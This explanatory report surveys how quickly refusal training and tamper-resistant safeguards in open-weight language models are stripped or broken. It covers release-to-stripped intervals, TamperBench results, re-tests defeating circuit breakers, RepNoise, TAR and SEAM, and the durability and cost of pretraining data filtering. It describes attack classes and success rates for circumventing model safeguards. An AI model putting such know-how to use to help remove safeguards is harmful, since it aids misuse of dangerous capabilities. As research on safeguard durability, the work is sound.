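A language model learns nearly everything it knows in a long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from books, websites and computer code. Refusal training comes afterwards and is much shorter. The model doesn't have to forget any chemistry or programming to learn to decline certain requests, so that knowledge stays in the weights and is included in every download.

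Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what a model knows separately from what it is willing to say. For knowledge, they used almost 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous expertise. They ignored the model's written reply and looked at which answer letter it rated most probable, so they could score even a model that would have refused. For willingness, they counted how many of about 1,100 openly dangerous requests the model went along with. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure:

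effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the amount by which this score rises when someone removes the model's refusals. A hypothetical model that answers 70 percent of the questions correctly and complies with 5 percent of the requests has a score of 3.5 percent. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95 percent without changing its accuracy, the score rises to 66.5 percent.

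Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights). The gap grew with size, as expected if larger models know more. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project, so the measure is better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous each one is.

The knowledge that refusal training leaves in a model matters less when the model is hosted, because users can attack the refusals only through prompts. Someone who has the weights can change the model itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 against prompt-based attacks and found that it may resist them better than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist prompts.

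Developers have not claimed that refusal training in open-weight models resists removal. OpenAI warned that it could be removed in the model card for its open models. Google told the Financial Times that removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models", in a report carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Removal therefore does not contradict the developers, but the time it takes still shows how long the protection lasted, which is what matters to anyone relying on it.

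### From release to the first stripped version

The shortest reported time between a model's release and the removal of its refusal training is 90 minutes. The developer of a removal tool told the Financial Times that he had done this with Google's Gemma 4. The figure is his own claim, and he can use a fast time to promote his software.

Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has firmer dates. EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) dates its release to 15:00 UTC on Friday 14 August 2026 and the first version stripped of its guardrails to Saturday, 9 to 33 hours later. The article also gives a figure of two days, which fits a second stripped version, made for home computers, that appeared on Sunday. EnGenious sells AI audits and has a commercial reason to alarm its readers, but the article lists each upload date, and these are easy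 to check.

The available dates give only a rough interval between the release of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the removal of its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights after two weeks of testing by selected security partners. OpenAI's president was responding to the launch by 17 August 2026, and Anthropic published its own tests of the model on 29 September. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after Anthropic's researchers removed its safety restrictions.

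An older case is Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. That October, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported cutting the refusal rate of its 70-billion-parameter version to about 1 percent. Hobbyists may well have been quicker. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use models with their safeguards removed, found that people were already uploading such models in April 2023, before Llama 2 was released.

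### The largest models

A model's size might help protect it, since few people can run a very large model, let alone alter it. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, and its successor Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even at half a byte each, K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer.

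Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025. A year later, *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, by Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, described experiments in removing its refusals. The paper shows that removal is possible in a model of that size, but a year is only an upper limit on how long it took, since someone may have done it earlier.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and there is no confirmed date for a version with its safeguards removed. That date would mean little for hacking, because an attacker might not have needed such a version. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. GLM-5.3's safeguards were little better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that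 simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had reached a similar view of the previous model, GLM-5.2.

The newest case is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced it on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, and Maier noted on 26 October that they were not out yet. On 11 November Stokel-Walker found an "unrestricted" version on offer. That version therefore appeared at most 16 days after the weights were released, or at most a week if Moonshot waited until its deadline. However, "unrestricted" is the uploader's label, and it isn't evidence that the model complies with requests it was trained to refuse or still works well.

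An attacker may also have less to recover from K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability itself. Removing refusals would not by itself restore a skill the model has lost.

| Model | Weights published | Stripped version reported | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | July 2023 | October 2023 | At most 3½ months | Researchers' tests |
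| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | July 2026 | At most a year | Researchers' tests |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Same day | 90 minutes | Tool author's claim |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | No confirmed date | Unknown | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | About a day | Upload date and the uploader's own tests |
| GLM-5.3 | About August 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Probably under 2 months | Researchers' tests |
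| Kimi K3.1 Pro | By 4 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 | At most 16 days | Uploader's advertisement |

The longest intervals come from researchers and the shortest from hobbyists. Much of the difference between a year and a day is probably publication delay, since researchers have to run experiments and write them up, while hobbyists can post a file as soon as they finish. The evidence for the short intervals is weaker, but even if the Gemma interval were ten times as long as claimed, it would be only 15 hours. Few of the other defenses with known dates fell that fast, apart from the Denuvo games of early 2026.

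### Minutes of work, thousands of copies

In May 2026 the Financial Times, working with the AI safety group Alice, removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. Meta had released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so the ten minutes measure the effort of removal, not how long the refusals lasted. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that removal used to take a more informed and persistent person, and that it is now much easier for the average person.

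Removing refusal training costs more for larger models, but the sums are small. Lermen and colleagues spent at most hundreds of dollars on Llama 2 in 2023. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at around a thousand dollars. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

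Most models stripped of their refusal training end up on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original stripped models uploaded there between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had compressed and repackaged these into 8,164 further copies, many small enough to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts had produced originals, and 61 percent of those accounts had published only one.

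Other counts differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 stripped models by March 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models were labeled as stripped. The tool's author claims that his software alone has produced more than 3,500, with 13 million downloads. Unless he is including repackaged copies, his count looks high, because 10a Labs' figures suggest the tool had produced roughly 1,200 originals by then.

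These totals are all in the thousands, but none is precise. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgment. It counted uploads, so the same weights can appear more than once, and it left out other sites and private copies.

Taking a model down has little effect once others have copied it. After 10a Labs collected its data, one account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remained elsewhere. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a stripped GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still on the site.

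### TamperBench's 21 models

Counting uploads can't show whether some models resist removal better than others, because people don't upload failed attempts. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacks on 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five had extra protection meant to resist tampering. Several others were base models, which have been through only the first stage of training and have no refusal training to lose.

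The researchers tried nine methods of tampering. Most involved training the model further on harmful material. Two used harmless material, to imitate a customer who damages the safeguards by accident, and one interfered with the model's internal states while it was running. For each combination of model and method, a program tried 40 settings. An automated grader then scored the model's replies to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

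Hossain and colleagues counted a setting only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 50 percent, for example, could fall no lower than 45 percent. They then reported the highest score among the remaining settings.

That score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Taking the best of 360 runs favors the attacker, although a real attacker can also try many runs. The best results from each harmful kind of tampering averaged 0.82 to 0.85 for the same ordinary models, so success did not depend on a single method.

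A model can score high after tampering partly because its refusals were already poor. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after. Further training on harmless material also weakened refusals, but far less. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 0.35 after such training.

Any resistance to tampering that ordinary safety training adds is small, and it doesn't appear reliably. In the Qwen3 family, trained versions scored lower than their base versions after harmful tampering, as expected if the training made them harder to tamper with. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama 3 family, the trained versions scored slightly higher than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they had stopped refusing.

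Larger models didn't resist tampering better either, though the evidence for this is thinner. Hossain and colleagues tried one kind of tampering on two larger models. Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion parameters and 0.81 at 8 billion, and Llama 3 scored 0.93 at 70 billion and 0.83 at 8 billion.

### Losing refusals and keeping ability

TamperBench limits how much accuracy a model may lose in an attack, because an attacker can ruin a model while removing its refusal training. When Hossain and colleagues lifted the limit and looked only for the most harmful-seeming replies, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro fell in one case from 59 to 18 percent, where guessing gives about 10 percent. Such a model complies with almost any request but has little knowledge left to answer it with. A record based on refusals alone would still list the attack as a success.

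Removal is also often incomplete. In a 2025 survey cited by 10a Labs, Sokhansanj examined 8,608 stripped models and found that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. The uploader of the stripped GLM-5.3 that stayed on Hugging Face says it still refuses 7.5 percent.

The uploader of the first stripped Qwen3.8-27B claims a much cleaner result, with refusals on one set of harmful requests falling from 99 percent to zero and general ability changing by no more than 1.3 percentage points. These are the uploader's own measurements, and people who share stripped models have no reason to advertise the damaged ones.

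Removing a model's refusals is therefore a separate event from removing them while keeping the model fully useful, and the second is much harder to date. If refusals count as broken when someone first uploads a version without them, Qwen3.8-27B's lasted about a day. If an outsider must first measure both compliance and ability, the uploader's figures don't count and the model is a censored case, meaning that no break has been recorded yet, though few people would conclude that its refusals are protecting anyone.

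TamperBench's rule is a sensible compromise because it requires compliance to rise while general ability stays largely intact, but it relies heavily on one test, MMLU-Pro. Models that lost at least 10 percent on MMLU-Pro usually also lost at least 10 percent on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions (in 79 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the test). A fall on MMLU-Pro therefore tends to signal wider damage, but a model with a steady score may still have lost other abilities, and performance on long tasks such as breaking into a network might suffer first.

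### What the intervals measure

Researchers had published general ways to remove refusals by 2024, before most of these models existed, and people have applied the same few ideas to one new model after another. The interval for refusal training is therefore the time someone needs to notice a release, download the model, run the method and post the result. The interval for a cipher also includes the time it takes to discover an attack.

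The best evidence for this comes from November 2025, when a new tool automated the removal of refusals. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original stripped models a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next few months. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. More people stripped models because it had become easier, not because the refusals had become four times weaker.

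People also choose which models to strip mainly for convenience. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run most easily on a laptop or a home graphics card, make up 41 percent of 10a Labs' collection. Larger models make up a smaller share of the uploads, but not because they are harder to tamper with, since those in TamperBench were at least as easy to tamper with. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 stripped models, only 1.7 percent of the 700,000 searched, but nobody had a reason to strip most of the others.

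10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects built on models stripped of their refusals, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37 percent, were general chatbots. Demand for these is higher when the underlying model is popular, so a well-known model of modest size will probably lose its refusals within days, while an obscure one might keep them indefinitely. For the largest models, the timing depends on the few people who have both the hardware to remove refusals and a reason to do it. Someone was advertising a stripped version of Kimi K3.1 Pro at most a little over two weeks after its release.

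## Circuit breakers and safeguards built to resist tampering

Since 2024, several research groups have published safeguards with stronger claims than ordinary refusal training, whose developers never promised that it would survive an attacker who holds the weights. Each group named attacks that its safeguard should withstand and tested it against them, so outsiders can check the claim and establish when it failed. Most of these safeguards change how a finished model processes harmful material. Another approach leaves that material out of the training data, and in most tests this has taken more work to undo.

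### Circuit breakers

Circuit-breaker training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. For a text x, let r₀(x) be the representation in the frozen copy and r(x) the representation in the model under training. The training minimizes

a · max(0, cos(r(harmful), r₀(harmful))) + b · ‖r(ordinary) − r₀(ordinary)‖

The cosine (cos) is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term reaches zero once the model's representation of harmful text is at right angles to the original one. The second term grows if the model's processing of ordinary text drifts. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the weights a and b equal.

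Zou and colleagues posted the method on 6 June 2024, with tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Across nine attacks and a test with no attack, the average share of harmful requests answered fell from 77 to 10 percent for Mistral and from 38 to 4 percent for Llama. Conversation scores hardly changed. One of the attacks, which requires access to the weights, alters the numbers that a model converts a prompt into, instead of the words. It succeeded on 15.7 percent of requests against Mistral and 9.6 percent against Llama.

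On 22 July, 46 days later, Schwinn and Geisler reported that a stronger version of that attack succeeded on 100 percent of requests against both models. Part of the increase came from collecting 20 replies to each request and counting the request as answered if any of them complied. Before that change, the rates were 57 and 52 percent, still several times the published figures.

The same attack also succeeded 100 percent of the time on three ordinary models, so the circuit breakers showed no benefit against it at full strength. Schwinn and Geisler had expected this because, in other fields, an attacker who can change a model's numerical inputs without limit always succeeds. They therefore take a low success rate as a sign that the test was too weak.

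It is less clear when circuit breakers failed on hosted models, where attackers can only type prompts. The results above don't show such a failure. Schwinn and Geisler mentioned in July 2024 that other outside testers were already finding handwritten prompts that worked. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which re-tested twelve defenses for language models, including circuit breakers. Most of the twelve had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The study closely resembles the earlier group re-tests of image-classifier defenses, which involved some of the same researchers.

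### RepNoise and TAR

Two other methods from 2024 defend against attackers who fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly after a batch of examples. Researchers usually measure a safeguard's strength by how many steps it withstands.

RepNoise, first posted on 23 May 2024, tries to remove harmful information by making the model's representations of it look random. In simplified form, it minimizes

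loss on ordinary text + a · distance(r(harmful), random noise)

Its designers reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, the model still refused more than 90 percent of the harmful questions in their test. They acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could defeat the safeguard.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, followed on 1 August. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a method that rehearses the attack during training. With θ standing for the model's weights, it minimizes

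a · average over attacks of L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ)) + b · L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

In each of 750 rounds, the training program simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps. L<sub>TR</sub> is low if the attacked model still lacks the forbidden knowledge, and L<sub>retain</sub> is low if the model handles ordinary text as before. The program then adjusts the original weights to lower both. The method resembles adversarial training, one of the few approaches that held up for image classifiers, but uses fine-tuning attacks in place of altered images.

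Tamirisa and colleagues tested models for forbidden knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where random guessing would score 25 percent. An unprotected Llama 3 model scored 70.5 percent. With their safeguard, TAR, the model scored 28.1 percent before tampering and an average of 35.2 percent after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. With each of the four rival methods they tested, it scored at least 61 percent after the same attacks. In the original version of the paper, they claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

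Both safeguards failed on 10 December 2024, when Qi and colleagues reported repeating the designers' own tests with small variations.

| Safeguard | First posted | Independent re-test | Interval | Designers' result | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 6 June 2024 | 22 July 2024 | 46 days | 15.7% and 9.6% of requests answered | 100% for both models |
| TAR | 1 August 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 131 days | No more than about 45% of biosecurity questions correct in three attacks | Over 60% in all three |
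| RepNoise | 23 May 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 201 days | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | About as harmful as the unprotected model |

The re-test figures for TAR and RepNoise are the worst results for the defense from five runs of each attack. The designers' figures fell within the range of the five, so they had reported an honest but favorable result. Someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat an attack as often as they like. If an attack has a 30 percent chance of working each time, a single test will make the defense look sound 70 percent of the time, but an attacker who tries five times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83 percent.

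The same paper supplied the end date for both TAR and RepNoise, so the 70-day difference between their intervals reflects only when each one came out. That end date may be too late for both. In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model with RepNoise answered 74.5 percent of harmful requests after tampering, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. If the first version already contained that comparison, RepNoise lasted 70 days. Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, also reported that one common form of fine-tuning largely defeated it, so on a strict reading, the paper that introduced TAR also contained its first break. Qi and colleagues point out that the TAR team did not emphasize this result in its security claims.

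The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps instead of 5,000, the kind of correction Qi and colleagues had asked for.

The revised paper's comparison also included circuit breakers, which did worse than plain refusal training. After fine-tuning, the model with circuit breakers answered 84.8 percent of requests. The designers of circuit breakers had made no claim about fine-tuning, so the result doesn't count as another break, but it suggests that a safeguard's resistance to prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to tampering.

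TAR's side effects were so severe that it was more a proof of concept than a product. Qi and colleagues found that the second release solved 5 percent of school mathematics problems in one test, down from 74 percent for the unprotected model. Its score on a coding test fell from 55 to 21 percent. It often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?" It also answered more harmful requests on other subjects than before, possibly because the training had weakened the model's original refusals. In one set of these requests, the share it answered rose from 4 to 19 percent.

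### Self-destructing safeguards

SEAM, a method published in 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. During training, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the model's error fastest, and each step moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM's central term is the cosine between two gradients:

cos(gradient on harmful text, gradient on ordinary text)

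Training pushes this value toward −1, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Every step that makes the model better at harmful tasks should make it worse at everything else, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but is useless.

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested SEAM and a version of TAR that protects refusals in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They used two well-known attacks that require little computation and no fine-tuning or other further training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered before any attack and after the most successful one.

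| Set of harmful requests | Refusal training only | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

Kuo and colleagues report that, across all the models they tested, attacks raised the share of requests answered from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. TAR is an exception on HarmBench, where it answered 29 percent of requests before any attack.

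SEAM gave little protection in this test. TAR did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because another part of the same paper gives 77 percent for TAR on HarmBench. The main results also favor the attacker, because they count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. Still, just ten variants, chosen in advance using other requests, achieved about 85 percent of the full set's success.

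Whether this counts as a break depends on what the designers claimed. They claimed that SEAM withstands fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Under a strict definition, the result does not refute that claim, and SEAM would remain a censored case in a survival estimate. Anyone who relied on SEAM to keep a public model from answering harmful requests would count the result as a break. Kuo and colleagues argue that such attacks are among the threats these safeguards are meant to address, and that attackers are likely to try them first because they require so few resources. If the result counts, SEAM lasted at most 17 months.

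*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached a similar conclusion about a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. It also found large increases in harmful replies from a model with safety built into its first stage of training.

Kuo and colleagues developed an additional training objective that lowered the success of their own attacks by 10 to 20 percent. They say so many different safeguards fail because the methods suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge behind them in place.

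### How the defenses rank under the same attacks

Designers of these defenses usually choose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred. TamperBench, whose attacks easily remove refusals from ordinary models, also ran them on models with these defenses.

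Hossain and colleagues first tested five protected versions of one Llama 3 model, using the weights the designers released. On their harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the unprotected model reached 0.88 under the most effective attack.

TAR ranked first, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But even before any attack, it answered only 18 percent of questions correctly on the MMLU-Pro general knowledge test, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected model. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, kept the model's abilities and somewhat reduced the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, lowering average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26. Under deliberate attack it scored 0.87, about the same as with no defense. Circuit breakers and the other two methods generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering.

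They then themselves applied seven defenses to each of three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine did the most damage, reducing the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 percent to below 10 percent, which is no better than guessing, but harmfulness after an attack still stayed at 0.70 or more.

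Which defense ranks highest therefore depends on how much of the model's ability a developer is willing to give up. TAR leads, but it left a model that people did not want to use. Hossain and colleagues ran these defenses with the settings recommended in the original papers. Better settings might help, but tuning two of the defenses specifically did not make either withstand a full-strength attack. The benchmark covers only safeguards that make a model refuse, so it does not test models that never learned the dangerous material.

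### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the data for a model's first stage of training, called pretraining, needs no new training objective. If D is the full collection of text and H the documents that a filter removes, the developer minimizes the ordinary prediction loss on what remains:

L(θ; D without H)

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist on dangerous biology, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents later in training, and took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

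The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, and scored near the level of guessing on one of the two sets of biosecurity questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject. They reported substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than ten times what they found for safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breakers ineffective.

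A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

Filtering training data also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove them, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant. If they are right, filtering could keep specific technical knowledge out of a model but couldn't replace refusal training for abuse or fraud.

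Later work also found data filtering harder to undo than another safeguard, but the size of the advantage differed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to make a finished model unlearn a subject. The tests used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU. Undoing the removal of whole documents, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did, took only 1.5 times as much. The two studies differ in subject, model size and rival method, so neither result refutes the other, but the smaller figure makes it less likely that a tenfold advantage holds generally.

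The reason for the resistance is also in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models in October 2026. In its tests, rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged, made it slower to fine-tune than the strongly filtered model. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. The result covers particular runs with a limited budget, and it doesn't show that filtered models are easier to restore than *Deep Ignorance* reported.

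As of early December 2026, almost 16 months after *Deep Ignorance* appeared, no outsider had shown that its models fail well below the stated 10,000 steps. It has already lasted longer than circuit breakers, TAR or RepNoise, but how long it will ultimately last is unknown, and fewer people may have tried to break it. A newer approach, *DETER* (2026), has the model suppress a subject throughout pretraining. In its designers' tests on medical text, it took substantially more fine-tuning to undo than either form of filtering. That paper dates from November 2026, so the absence of a break is still almost no evidence of durability.

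### Eighty dollars for a protein model

A safeguard can withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and still offer little protection, because those steps are cheap. The four fine-tuning runs behind each *Deep Ignorance* result took about 17 hours on two specialized processors. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one full run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They note that this assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

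Their own experiments, published in October 2026 with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, concern models trained on protein sequences instead of text. These models help biologists predict how a protein will behave, but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the weights of these models. Some, including the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already leave viral data out of the training set, but nobody had measured how much work it takes to undo this.

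Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with viral proteins either included or filtered out. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. Most of the filter's effect came from a single family of viruses.

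Fine-tuning on the withheld data restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one processor, cost $47 to $79, and used at most about 0.4 percent as many tokens as the original training. The institute (AISI) called the filter "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

This is better understood as the first measurement of the filter's strength than as a break in the strict sense, because the models' developers had not claimed that the filter would resist fine-tuning.

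Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took three to six times as much computation as restoring the 650-million-parameter model, which is about a fifth as large. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a 300-billion-parameter model would cost roughly 5,000 to 8,000 dollars. That size is far outside the range tested, and the evidence on how recovery changes with scale is mixed. The share of the original training needed for recovery grew with size in the protein models, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that it shrank in language models.

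An attacker with enough money and data can train an unfiltered model from scratch, so defeating a filter or any other safeguard in the weights never has to cost more than that. Tamirisa and colleagues limit their own claim in the same way, by assuming that the attacker spends far less than the original developer did.

### What a 15-minute safe is worth

Defenders reply that a safeguard doesn't need to last forever to be useful. Qi and colleagues, who broke two such safeguards, accept that these methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage is also progress. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis from the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that data filtering for biological models slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them outright.

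O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bottleneck for attackers who fine-tune a model. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. But the harmless question sets and documents that researchers use as stand-ins for dangerous biology cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and consult experts, though they say that nobody has studied how good the data would have to be.

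The 50-dollar and 200,000-dollar figures describe different attackers. An attacker who already has the right data pays only for computation, while one who lacks it faces an obstacle and may not know enough to recognize good data. A filter therefore most hinders people with little expertise, who are also the people a capable model would help most.

The TL-15 rating for safes, which Qi and colleagues cite, is an example of an honest claim about resistance to tampering. It covers only 15 minutes of attack with common burglary tools, so a burglar who gets in with better tools or more time doesn't refute it. A similar rating for a filtered model might cover 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a specified kind of data. Much of the trouble with TAR was that its claimed resistance to 5,000 steps held for some ways of running the attack but not for others an attacker would also try.

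Released models differ from safes in two ways. A guard can interrupt a burglar, but nobody interrupts an attacker working on a downloaded model at home. An attacker who removes a model's safeguards can also share the result, whereas opening one safe doesn't open the others. If 1,000 people download the altered model, a 100-dollar attack has cost ten cents per user. Raising the cost to 10,000 dollars would bring that to ten dollars, which would still deter hardly anyone who can download the file. The added cost protects the model only until someone pays it and shares the result.

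Filtering training data may have an advantage over refusal training because fewer people have a reason to undo it. Few of the hobbyists who strip refusals from models would want specialist knowledge of dangerous viruses.

A low rating can be enough for a model that stays with its provider, because the provider can limit the number of fine-tuning steps and screen customers' data. Hossain and colleagues tested similar conditions, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful examples. After they tuned the Booster defense for those conditions, it reduced one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Even a low rating would therefore have to come from a test of the particular model.

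## What shortens or lengthens the time to a break

How long a defense lasts depends on its circumstances as well as its design. The main circumstances are what attackers can access, how many capable people try to break the defense, whether the defender can repair it, and how much work an attempt takes. For example, when a provider limits how far customers can fine-tune a model, an attack becomes harder even though the model itself is no stronger.

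### What attackers can get at

AI safeguards rely on restricted access much more heavily than ciphers do. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measures the effect of one such safeguard, a set of separate AI programs that screen each request and answer and block anything that fits a written description of forbidden content. Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts meant to get past safeguards and tried them on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and made the model about 24 percent more expensive to run.

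Someone with that model's weights could run it without the classifiers. Only its refusal training would be left, which stopped 14 percent of the prompts, and the attacker could remove that training too.

According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, AISI's experts broke the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended hosted models. But they broke the safeguards of some hosted models about as fast as those of the open ones, so keeping the weights private helps only if the provider uses its control over the model to defend it.

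### How many experts have looked

When an attack on a cipher appears after ten years, Bernstein thinks a shortage of experts is a simpler explanation for the delay than the difficulty of finding the attack. He accepts that some attacks may need a long chain of ideas, each building on the last. But few people are able and willing to analyze ciphers in public, and they have a huge number of proposals to get through. An old, unbroken scheme may therefore be one that hardly anybody has examined.

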